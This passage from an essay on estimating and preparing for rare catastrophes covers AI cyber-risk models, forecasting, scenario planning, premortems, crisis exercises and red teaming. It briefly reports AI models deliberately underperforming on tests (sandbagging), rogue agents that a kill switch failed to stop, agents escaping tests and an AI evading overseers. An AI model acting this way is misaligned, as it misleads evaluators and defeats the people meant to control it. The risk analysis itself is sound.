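Each result was 2 to 3.5 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the three results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 17 to 1. But the same advances in language models probably produced all three, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single result.

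The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so they may also have underestimated the danger, though not necessarily by much. A superforecaster might give a 50% chance that AI capable of causing extinction will exist before 2100, and a 1% chance that such AI would cause extinction if it exists, which makes the overall risk 0.5%. Learning that progress is faster than expected could raise the first probability to 100% at most, doubling the overall risk to 1%. To reach the experts' 3%, this superforecaster would also have to raise their estimate of how dangerous such AI would be, and AI performance on a mathematics test is little evidence about that.

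Forecasts from different panels are also hard to compare. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* thought the gap between the tournament's forecasts and those of Samotsvety, another forecasting group, was large enough to suggest a real disagreement, but warned that the two groups had answered questions with different criteria.

### How the form changes the answer

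People's estimates of very small probabilities depend partly on the form they fill in. Suppose a hundred people all believe a disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, but the form accepts only whole percentages. If 80 of them write 0 and 20 write 1%, the average is 0.2%, or 200 times what any of them believes. The median is zero, which nobody believes either. Even on a form that accepts decimals, some people will write 1% because that is how they usually say "unlikely", a habit that Freitas-Groff also mentions.

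Asking people for a probability as "1 in how many" makes it easier to give smaller values, but it can bias answers downward. Someone who writes "1 in a million" and someone who writes "1 in a billion" may both mean "practically never", even though the first is a thousand times as likely as the second.

The reported probability also depends on how the forecasts are summarized. If nine forecasters say 1 in 10,000 and a tenth says 10%, the ordinary average is 1%, the geometric mean is 0.02% and the median is 0.01%. A newspaper could report any of these as what forecasters think. It is safer to publish all the answers, along with the exact question, because wording alone can change forecasts substantially. In the survey of AI researchers, forecasts for "tasks" and "occupations" were 69 years apart.

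### Dividing a scenario into steps

Experts may find it easier to judge one step of a disaster than the whole disaster. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed at the research organisation SaferAI, that uses this idea.

Researchers begin by choosing scenarios. For cyberattacks, their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack allow 560 combinations. They discard the implausible ones and keep a small set that represents past attacks and the ways AI could help attackers. For each scenario, they estimate how many attackers there are, how many times a year each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. To estimate the chance of success, they divide the attack into stages, such as getting into a network and then spreading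 through it, and estimate the probability of completing each stage, assuming the attacker has completed the one before.

Analysts first estimate the risk from attackers without AI, using incident reports and case histories. To estimate how AI changes that risk, they use *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test tasks. An expert looks at a task and estimates, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malicious software if it used an AI model that could do that task but nothing harder. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty links test results to risk, so analysts can use a new model's benchmark results to estimate its risk.

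For each question, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They discuss their answers as a group and then answer again. A simulation like those used for reactors then combines the ranges, except that each run draws all its values from one expert, chosen at random. This preserves links between an expert's answers. For example, someone who expects AI to help a lot at one stage may also expect it to help a lot at the next.

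*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted worked on only one scenario, in which criminals lock the files of a small or medium-sized company and demand a ransom. A full set of answers would have required 50 estimates per expert in each round (ten quantities at five difficulty levels), so the team skipped steps that were already at least 85% likely to succeed without AI.

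The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because only probabilities are capped at 100%. One expert's estimate of the number of attackers with AI was only a third of the figure for attackers without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

To cover the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity specialists. In the ransom scenario, which human experts also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. Claude also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI model that could do harder tasks. One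 human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The estimates suggested that the AI available in October 2025 had raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and the tenfold gap is a good reason to follow that advice.

They also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is reassuring about obvious mistakes, but the test involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

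### How uncertainty multiplies

Imagine criminal groups that use an AI model to help them lock hospitals' computers and demand a ransom. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of then reaching the main systems unnoticed | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that the hospital's backups then fail | 5% | 10% | 20% |
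| Damage per successful attack | $25 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$250,000** | **$8 million** | **$256 million** |

Each row's high value is four times its low value, a range most experts would consider narrow. But multiplying the five rows makes the highest product 4⁵, or 1,024, times the lowest.

The true range may be narrower, because overestimates in some rows can cancel underestimates in others. Suppose each row has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the middle figure is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor, and the errors are independent. A simulation would then give a 90% range of about $1.7 million to $38 million.

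Errors with a common cause will not cancel, just as a shared fault can disable both backup pumps in the earlier example. For example, an AI model that is more capable than its tests showed could attract more attackers and help them at every stage. In the extreme case where all five rows rise and fall together, the 90% range is the full $250,000 to $256 million. The average also rises, from about $12 million with independent errors to around $70 million, because the rare very bad cases become more likely.

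Murray and colleagues recognise that an AI system might do badly on a test because the testers failed to draw out its full abilities, or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Either would make every scenario that relies on the test look too safe. Their method doesn't yet account for either problem, or for the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it becomes easier.

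The method also leaves out two things that matter especially for catastrophes. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average attack, so the method probably understates the total damage when a few attacks cause most of it. It also makes no allowance for ways an attack could succeed that are missing from the model. Analysts can add one, called a *leak term*, which would serve the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, although its true value is almost certainly higher.

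Comparing safeguards can still be useful. In the hospital example, halving the chance that backups fail halves the expected damage, whether it was $250,000 or $256 million. In the model, modest help from AI at every step can also greatly increase the expected damage. If AI raised the number of attempts and each of the three probabilities by 50%, the expected damage would be about five times as high.

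### Broad bands in place of exact figures

Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that anyone can give an exact probability for an unprecedented event, so they ask assessors to choose from broad bands. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, they write out the steps by which it could lead to harm. They then choose a likelihood band and one of six severity levels, from minor harm to global catastrophe. They must also write down their evidence and assumptions, and a spreadsheet combines the results into a report card.

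This method covers more kinds of harm than SaferAI's, but in less detail. Wisakanto and colleagues defend the choice by saying that a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is reasonable for a danger that nobody has mapped, since the largest errors probably come from overlooked scenarios.

Probability bands show uncertainty but do not reduce it. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the chance of all three happening is between one in a million and 1 in 1,000. If a regulator's limit is 1 in 100,000, the assessment can't show whether the system meets it. Bands can also exaggerate small differences, because two nearly equal estimates may fall on either side of a boundary.

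### Setting a threshold that evidence can cross

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing limits on the probability of harm as well as on what a model can do, and calculating that probability with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each box represents something uncertain and each arrow shows that one box affects the probabilities in another. When new evidence changes one box, a computer updates the rest. The paper's case study is phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to trick people into revealing passwords or other information.

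A small network with invented numbers shows how this could work. A regulator decides to act if the chance that phishing losses will double next year exceeds 10%. Before any tests, there is a 20% chance that a new AI model can write convincing personal messages on a large scale. If it can, losses have a 40% chance of doubling; if not, 2%. The overall chance is

(0.2 × 0.4) + (0.8 × 0.02) = 9.6%

which is just below the threshold. The model then takes a test that 90% of models with this ability pass, along with 10% of models without it. It passes, which raises the probability that it has the ability from 20% to 69%, and the chance that losses will double to 28%. The regulator should now act. Suppose email companies then introduce filters that reduce the 40% to 10%. The overall chance falls to 7.5%, below the threshold again, although the AI model has not changed.

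A limit on ability alone would not account for the effect of the filters. But the example also depends on the 40%, which no test of the AI model could have measured. Larger networks need many more such numbers, since a box with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. Standard networks also can't represent a loop, such as criminals changing their messages to get past the new filters and the filters then having to change in response.

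### What the 2026 workshop could not resolve

The 22 experts at the workshop discussed both SaferAI's method and Bayesian networks for thresholds. They did not agree on which kind of diagram suits which risk, how detailed a model should be, or how often to update it. They did think new evidence should prompt an update, regardless of the schedule.

Many of the participants' concerns were about data. Benchmarks show whether an AI system has an ability but not how often people will use it to do harm, and they stop being informative once every leading system does well on them. Incident reports often leave out whether AI played any part. As criminals use AI more routinely, it will become harder to find out what they could have done without it, which is the baseline SaferAI uses to measure AI's effect. AI-simulated experts could make estimates cheaper, but a capable system might give misleading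 answers about the danger of AI, and nobody has enough real outcomes to check them against.

Participants also noted that existing models may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a small part of what could go wrong. A lower bound can help a company decide what to fix first, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough to release.

The most serious unresolved problem was validation. An insurer can compare a flood model with decades of floods, but nobody can compare a model of AI catastrophe with past AI catastrophes. As Jackson and colleagues put it, waiting for the outcomes that could validate a model would defeat its purpose. The participants suggested some partial checks:

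- **Varying the inputs.** If the result barely changes when one estimate changes a lot, that estimate doesn't need to be accurate. If small changes reverse the conclusion, nobody should rely on it.
- **Testing single steps.** In an *uplift study*, researchers give some volunteers an AI model and measure how much better they do at a task. They can compare the result with what the risk model predicted for that step.
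- **Comparing several models.** Two models may disagree about the total damage but agree on which safeguard helps most.

Testing single steps seems the most valuable check, because it compares a prediction with something that happened. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such studies begin, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. The other two checks can show that a model is fragile, but not that it is right. Models that draw on the same few experts or the same benchmarks may agree because they share a mistake.

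Testing one step also provides little evidence about the links between steps. Researchers could measure exactly how much an AI model helps a novice write malicious software and still be badly wrong about how many novices would try. For scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, even the steps are disputed, and there is no pre-AI rate to use as a baseline.

### Should anyone publish a number?

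One objection to publishing such estimates is that they can seem more precise than they are. A figure like 0.38% looks like a measurement, and readers may forget that it is the middle of a set of opinions. Workshop participants made a similar complaint about very detailed models, whose many steps can make a guess look more accurate than it is.

Another objection is *anchoring*, the tendency to start from a number one has seen and adjust it too little. Freitas-Groff sees some benefit in this, because a reference class can put a person's first guess in roughly the right range. But if the starting number is bad, later guesses will tend to stay near it too. In SaferAI's method, experts see the estimate for attackers without AI before they give their own, so they might adjust too little from it.

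The main argument for publishing numerical estimates is that they make it easier to see assumptions that a verbal description can leave unclear. Two experts may agree that AI "significantly" increases the risk of cyberattacks when one means by 10% and the other means tenfold. If they write down an estimate for each step, they may find that they disagree only about the number of attackers, and can then look for evidence about that.

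The history of reactor safety supports this argument, but it also shows that numbers can be challenged only if the people who publish them include their working and their ranges. The Lewis committee could challenge the control-rod calculation because the Reactor Safety Study had recorded its steps, but the committee struggled to check much of the rest of the study.

For AI, it therefore seems reasonable to use probability estimates to compare safeguards and locate disagreements, but not yet to certify that a system's risk is below a limit. The estimates will improve only if somebody checks them against what happens. If a risk model predicts that AI will make ransom attacks ten times as costly and losses stay flat, its authors have to find out why. Researchers can do this for ransom attacks because such attacks are frequent, but they have no comparable way to check an estimate of extinction.

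## Do scenarios and rehearsals make planners prepare for neglected failures?

Planners can prepare for a failure without knowing how likely it is. A hospital's managers might talk through three days without mains electricity and realise that their generator fuel would last only one day. They can then buy a bigger tank. Scenario analysis applies the same idea to whole organisations and to futures that may be decades away.

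### Scenarios at Shell

The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous. Around 1970 its planners, among them Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, began writing alternative futures because they no longer trusted single forecasts. Organisations that use scenarios today usually follow steps like these:

1. Choose a decision and a period, such as whether to build a refinery that will run for twenty years.
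2. Separate what is nearly settled from what is still open. The number of thirty-year-olds in ten years' time is nearly settled, while the next government's energy policy is open.
3. Pick the two or three open questions that matter most to the decision.
4. Write a few stories that answer those questions differently, and explain in each how events got there.
5. Test the plan against every story, and change it if it fails badly in one.
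6. List early signs that would show which story is coming true.

Wack described in *Harvard Business Review* in 1985 how his first scenarios failed. They mostly described the oil price going up or down, which managers already knew could happen. For the next set, his team asked what the governments of oil-exporting countries wanted. Some already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep increasing production as demand grew. The planners concluded that cheap and plentiful oil was coming to an end. In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled. Wack believed the scenarios had helped Shell's managers respond faster than their competitors.

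This is weak evidence that scenarios work in general. It concerns one company, it comes from the man who led the work, and we can't know how the company would have done in 1973 without the scenarios. A company that prepares for several futures will also often be able to point to one that came true.

### The reasonable worst case

Governments use scenarios in their national risk registers. For each hazard, British officials write a *reasonable worst case*, which is the worst version they consider plausible enough to plan for. Specialists estimate how likely that version is and score the harm it would do, and officials plot all the hazards on one grid. They also look for consequences that many hazards share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. Generators bought for floods may then help in an emergency that nobody listed.

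Whether a scenario helps planners prepare depends a lot on which versions of the event officials leave out. Britain's 2017 risk register had separate entries for pandemic influenza and other new infectious diseases. Its worst case for influenza was up to half the population falling ill and as many as 750,000 people dying, compared with several thousand falling ill and up to 100 dying for the other diseases. The estimate of up to 100 deaths was in line with recent experience, since SARS had killed nobody in Britain in 2003. Covid-19, which belonged in the entry for other diseases, later killed more than 200,000 people there.

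Some of Britain's preparations for influenza were useful against Covid-19, but the official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios and rely less on a single reasonable worst case for each risk.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

A *premortem* is a shorter exercise that a team can do in an afternoon. The psychologist Gary Klein made it popular, and his *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) sets out the steps. The leader explains the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

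Klein mainly argues that people with doubts often keep quiet while a group is planning. In one premortem, a team member who had said nothing during a long kick-off meeting pointed out that a piece of military software would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. An engineer who criticises a plan on the eve of a launch may look disloyal, but in a premortem everybody has to criticise it.

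Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which he says found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at *correctly* identifying the reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that Klein misstates the result. People who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen, but the experimenters did not assess whether the reasons were any good, and a longer list doesn't help a team if the extra reasons are bad.

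Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak and asked them to evaluate it in one of five ways, including a premortem. Collins reports that the premortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or listing only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

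Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Nobody carried out the students' plan, so there was no result to compare their confidence with. The later rise in confidence is also hard to interpret, because the students may have fixed the plan's worst faults or may only have felt better after discussing them.

An experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016) is more useful to a safety planner because it assessed the quality of the answers. Collins reports that they divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to identify the risks of adding a new type of fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, then scored every risk for creativity and plausibility and counted those that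 scored above 70 on both.

The premortem teams found significantly more of these good risks and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding "black swans", damaging surprises that planners had missed in the real project the exercise was based on. This is the best evidence in favour of premortems, though the 101 participants formed only about twenty teams, or about ten for each method.

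Practitioners also report good results. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and reported that they had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. But the contractors were evaluating a method they already used, and the review had no comparable group of projects without premortems.

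### From a list of risks to a changed plan

Listing risks helps only if someone then acts on them. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held premortems early in a year-long project to make a computer game. On average, a team found 17.8 reasons why its game might fail and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Many of the reasons concerned complexity, such as having too many levels. Most teams thought of solutions, but surprisingly few then simplified their game.

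*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies that Gandhi ran with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer. The 2,345 participants predicted basketball or American football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, while others imagined success, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything. Premortems reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success, but did not make people more likely to act to improve their results.

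One possible reason is that people who did a premortem more often blamed their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. A nuclear plant planner who blames an imagined meltdown on "an earthquake nobody could have foreseen" hasn't identified anything to repair. It may help to ask, after each reason, what would have limited the damage. In this example, the planner would then consider the height of the backup generators.

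These studies dealt with games, predictions and personal goals, and people might think harder about a possible meltdown. But a meltdown would also be much more expensive to prevent, which gives planners a stronger motive to list possible failures without preparing for them.

### Can scenarios make a disaster seem too likely?

Scenarios seem to make people less certain about the future. In experiments published in 1993, the management scholar Paul Schoemaker found that students who worked through several plausible scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. For example, someone who had been sure a price would stay between $60 and $80 might now say $45 to $110. Wider ranges are usually an improvement, because people tend to make their ranges too narrow.

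But imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, even though imagining it provides no new evidence. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did.

Breaking an event into parts has a similar effect, which psychologists call *unpacking*. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. Some estimated the chance of a natural cause as a whole, while others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. Tversky and Koehler did the same with unnatural causes, which they split into accidents, homicide and the rest:

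| Cause of death | Asked as a whole | Sum of the parts | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | About 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | About 8% |

Unpacking raised both estimates, which made the first more accurate and the second less accurate. The students had no way of telling which estimate had improved.

Tversky and Koehler explained this with a simple model. A person judging whether A or B will happen weighs the *support*, *s*, that comes to mind for each:

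P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the ways A could happen brings more support to mind, so if A consists of A₁ and A₂,

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose an engineer's support for "the plant will fail" is 1 and for "the plant will run safely" is 9. The engineer then judges the chance of failure to be 1/10, or 10%. If a colleague describes two routes to failure, each with a support of 1, the engineer's estimate rises to 2/11, or about 18%, although the plant is the same.

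The effect of scenarios depends on the examples planners choose. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that listing atypical examples could make the whole category seem less likely. A planner who illustrates "the power might fail" only with a meteorite strike may leave colleagues thinking that a power failure is unlikely.

Workshops on rare disasters are particularly prone to unpacking, because people seldom assign a probability below 1% to anything they are asked to consider. If a team gives 1% to each of eight routes to disaster, its estimates imply a total risk of about 8%. A team that gives 1% to each of twenty routes reaches almost 20%, and the difference may only reflect its longer list.

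Scenarios can therefore correct an underestimate of a failure's probability or replace it with an overestimate, and planners can't tell which has happened from the size of the change. The risk is smaller if they use scenarios only to find weaknesses, and estimate probabilities another way. Otherwise, they can at least write down an estimate before the workshop and ask afterwards which new fact justifies any change.

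### Writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose *dark speculation*, in which one team writes detailed accounts of imaginary AI disasters and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and what it would cost. The underwriters should find it easier to call a story far-fetched because they did not invent it.

The proposal divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Each new story moves a disaster from the third group to the second, so planners can prepare for it before it happens. Carpenter and colleagues want to counteract what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the *Lucretius problem*, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record. Taleb named it after the Roman poet Lucretius, who he says wrote that a fool believes the tallest mountain he has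 seen is the tallest there is. The British officials who allowed for 100 deaths from a new disease may have made this mistake.

American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. Under a federal programme, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack to insurers and asks what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb goes off in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters radioactive caesium. The Treasury specifies the street corner, the size of the bomb and the direction of the wind. Insurers then look up which buildings and workers they cover in the affected area.

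This is a good precedent for estimating damage but a poor one for estimating probability, because the Treasury asks insurers mainly to estimate losses. An insurer can calculate those from its own list of policies, but it has no comparable data for estimating how often someone will attack Atlanta.

Carpenter and colleagues also use a mathematical model to estimate what an organisation loses by not speculating. Disasters of type *k* arrive at random at a rate of λₖ per year and cause an average loss of ξₖ, so they cost λₖ × ξₖ in an average year. An analyst who does not speculate still notices each type with some probability πₖ. Compared with the analyst who does, this one is out by an average of

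Σ (πₖ − 1) × λₖ × ξₖ

which is negative whenever πₖ is below 1. The figures in this example are invented:

| Imagined disaster | Chance per year | Damage | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents shut down a payment network | 1 in 100 | $2 billion | $20 million |
| They black out one region | 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50 million |
| They black out several countries | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million |
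| Total | | | $170 million |

An analyst who has a 20% chance of noticing each of these will estimate $34 million on average, which is $136 million too low by the speculator's estimate.

But the λs and ξs in the formula are the underwriters' estimates, so it measures how far apart two analysts' estimates are, not how far either is from the truth. If the underwriters made every probability ten times too high, the true total is $17 million, and the analyst who ignored most of the stories is much closer to it. More than half of the $170 million also comes from the third disaster, whose probability is the hardest to estimate.

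Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume these average out to zero. They separately consider anxious underwriters, who could give one terrifying story such a high probability that a regulator bans or delays a technology without good reason. Calm underwriters would prevent this by giving the story a lower probability. The model can't be used to predict whether an organisation would get anxious or calm underwriters, and experts on cyberattacks or AI have very few real disasters to calibrate their estimates against.

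The model also simplifies by ignoring harm that builds up slowly and treating disasters as independent. In practice, criminals who discover a new method often use it repeatedly, and a blackout can cause a financial crisis. Carpenter and colleagues also recognise that writers may keep producing variations on familiar stories, and that criminals could learn from published ones. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, because an AI system trying to evade its overseers might choose something the overseers had not imagined.

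Scenarios may turn out to be more valuable than prices for the risks. In one scenario, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a poison and spreads it on the New York subway. Writing out the steps reveals several points at which somebody could intervene. For instance, suspicious requests to the model could prompt a check on nearby laboratories. Planners can look for such points without knowing whether the chance of this attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

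### Hurricane Pam

Many rehearsals are *tabletop exercises*, in which participants sit together and talk through what they would do as an organiser feeds them news.

In July 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) brought together several hundred officials in Louisiana to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. Its winds reached 120 miles per hour, and its floodwater came over the levees around New Orleans. Officials worked out how to rescue people from rooftops and estimated that they would need about 1,000 shelters. They also knew that roughly 100,000 residents had no car.

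Thirteen months after the exercise, Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of New Orleans. According to a Senate committee's 2006 report, *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared*, a shortage of money had delayed the meetings meant to complete the plans, and officials had not finished the transport plan. Rescuers followed an idea from the exercise and took people by boat to patches of high ground, but many waited there for buses, some without food or water.

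Louisiana had improved one part of its preparations, the plan for opening both sides of its motorways to outbound traffic. It did so mainly because a real storm, Hurricane Ivan, had caused enormous traffic jams in September 2004. Perhaps officials found it easier to get money and attention for a problem that had kept voters stuck in traffic for twelve hours.

The exercise's planners also overestimated the death toll. They expected more than 60,000 deaths, but Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, partly because most residents had left beforehand. The lack of buses was still a real problem, and officials could have solved it without knowing how many people would die.

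### A pandemic exercise

In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic in Britain. The government's report listed 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. Hospitals planned to free up beds by discharging patients, for example, but the report raised the concern that social care might be unable to look after them.

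By June 2020, months after Covid-19 began spreading in Britain, the government had completed work on only eight of the 22 lessons. That spring, hospitals had discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes, many without a test for the virus. The later inquiry heard that officials had put pandemic work on hold partly to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

Cygnus also missed important weaknesses, because participants could discover only the problems that arose in the scenario they were given. The exercise began in the seventh week of the imaginary pandemic, when the virus was already widespread, so nobody practised stopping it at the start through mass testing or a lockdown.

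An exercise takes a few days and looks like a success if it finds a weakness, but repairing the weakness takes years and has to compete for funding with everything else in the budget. Both governments funded the exercises and then fell behind on the repairs, much as the game developers did with their premortems. We can't tell from two well-known failures how often this happens, because people seldom write about exercises whose lessons prevented a disaster. It would be easier to judge if organisations published what they had repaired as well as what they had learned.

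### Rehearsing an AI crisis

Several organisations now hold exercises about AI. RAND, an American research organisation, ran 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026 to find out how governments and other institutions should prepare. In each game, artificial general intelligence (AGI) advanced faster than governments could manage, and players had to decide what to do immediately and in the longer term. Two of the five scenarios were about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. RAND called the other three "Cyber Surprise", "Remote Control" and "Business and Civil Society".

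RAND used the players' feedback to list the issues players thought they would need to address, and the abilities and ready-made instructions, or "playbooks", they thought they would need, if public trust, the economy and technical control were all at risk of collapse. RAND ran 26 games with five scenarios, so it could give the same crisis to several groups. If group after group finds that nobody knows who may order a data centre to shut down, the gap is probably real. But the list reflects players' opinions about what would help, and no crisis has yet tested them.

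Axios reported in October 2026 that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios but said it did not treat these as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

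The story spread quickly, but all the coverage goes back to one Axios report. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprints the Axios text, and NDTV attributes its account to Axios throughout. Some details changed in the retelling. Axios cited an attack on South Korean financial companies in which a hacker had allegedly used AI tools to steal customers' data. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* says instead that "rogue AI agents reportedly hit two banks", which is more frightening and describes a different kind of failure.

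According to Axios, the companies' planning concentrates on a public and political revolt, and above all on educating members of Congress. Executives believe that regulation can't pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will propose after a disaster. It is sensible to consider laws before an emergency, when there is time to think, but rehearsing testimony to Congress would not by itself enable a company to stop a runaway agent.

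Some of the obstacles Axios describes would make useful subjects for a more practical exercise. Many capable models are free to download, so switching off a company's servers would not stop the copies on other people's computers. Politicians of both parties support requiring a "kill switch" for advanced AI, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that had to pause testing because its kill switch did not stop a rogue agent. Executives in a tabletop exercise would probably have assumed that the switch worked.

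The forecast of a major event within a year is hard to evaluate. People inside the companies know about incidents that outsiders don't, and they have recently seen agents escape from tests. But anyone who has spent weeks imagining a cyberattack on the power grid is likely to think such an attack more probable, as Carroll's volunteers did with their candidates. Axios did not say how many people it asked or how large an event had to be to count as major.

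### Why a game does not give a probability

Imagine that 10 of 26 games about an AI crisis ended in disaster. It would be wrong to conclude that AI has a 38% chance of causing one, because the organisers began every game with the crisis already under way. The overall chance is

P(disaster) = P(crisis) × P(disaster | crisis)

ignoring disasters that arrive in some other way. The games provide no information about the first term. If the chance of such a crisis is 1%, the result is 0.4%, and if it is 50%, the result is 19%.

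Even the second term is doubtful, because players have only a few hours and nothing to lose. They may take risks that a real minister would avoid, or cooperate with rivals the minister would distrust. The organisers also decide what happens after each move. If they believe that an escaped AI agent would be almost impossible to stop, few of their players will stop it. Running a hundred more games under the same rules would measure that belief more precisely but would not test whether it is true.

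A game can still show that something is possible. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked that nobody, however careful, can list the things that would never occur to them. In a game, other people supply some of those things, and a single unexpected move by an opponent is enough to show planners a gap.

Games and drills are also good for checking whether a plan is feasible. If an evacuation plan needs 600 buses and the city can find drivers for only 200, the plan will fail no matter how rare hurricanes are. Similarly, an AI developer can run an unannounced drill to measure how long its staff take to stop a training run after an alarm. According to California's lawsuit, stopping a run took OpenAI two hours in September 2026. A second drill six months after the first would show whether the delay had been shortened.

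## What can red teaming find, and what does a clean result show?

The person who designs a drill chooses which weakness it will test. In *red teaming*, other people make that choice, and their job is to find weaknesses that the owners of a plan or system have missed. The term covers two separate practices. Military and intelligence staff challenge the assumptions behind a plan, while security specialists attack a working system, such as a bank's computer network. At the imaginary plant with two backup pumps, a military red team would ask whether both pumps could fail together, and security testers would try to get into the pump room.

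### Challenging a plan

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) sets out how to run a formal red team. The main steps are:

1. A sponsor, who must be prepared to act on the findings, sets the question and gives the team its authority.
2. The team leader recruits about six people. Some should know the subject well, and others should be good analysts who are new to it.
3. The leader gets the team access to the information behind the plan, and the team checks whether the planners' sources are reliable and fairly quoted.
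4. The team lists the plan's assumptions, including unstated ones. Phrases such as "typically" and "experience has shown" often give these away.
5. For each assumption, the team asks what evidence supports it, when it might be false and what would then happen to the plan. It rates the assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported.
6. The team reports to the sponsor and usually to the planners as well.

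At the imaginary plant, the team would find the assumption that the backup pumps fail independently. If it then learned that the same mechanic services both pumps on the same day, it would rate the assumption unsupported. That assumption made the risk look about fifty times too low in the earlier calculation.

The ministry lists normalcy bias among the errors that red teaming should counter. For events that planners dismiss as too unlikely, it recommends imagining an extreme change in each factor in the plan and working out the effect.

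### Attacking a system

The Cyber Scheme (2026), a British organisation that examines security testers, defines red teaming as testing an organisation's defences by imitating an attack designed to evade detection. It complains that clients often buy red teaming, whether or not they need it, because they think it is better than ordinary security testing.

In CBEST, the Bank of England's red-teaming scheme for financial firms, the firm and its regulator first agree which services matter most and what the testers may do. Only a few people at the firm know about the test. Specialists then study who might attack the firm and how, and the testers imitate those attackers while the firm's ordinary security staff try to stop them. Afterwards the two sides compare their records, and the firm draws up a plan for repairs.

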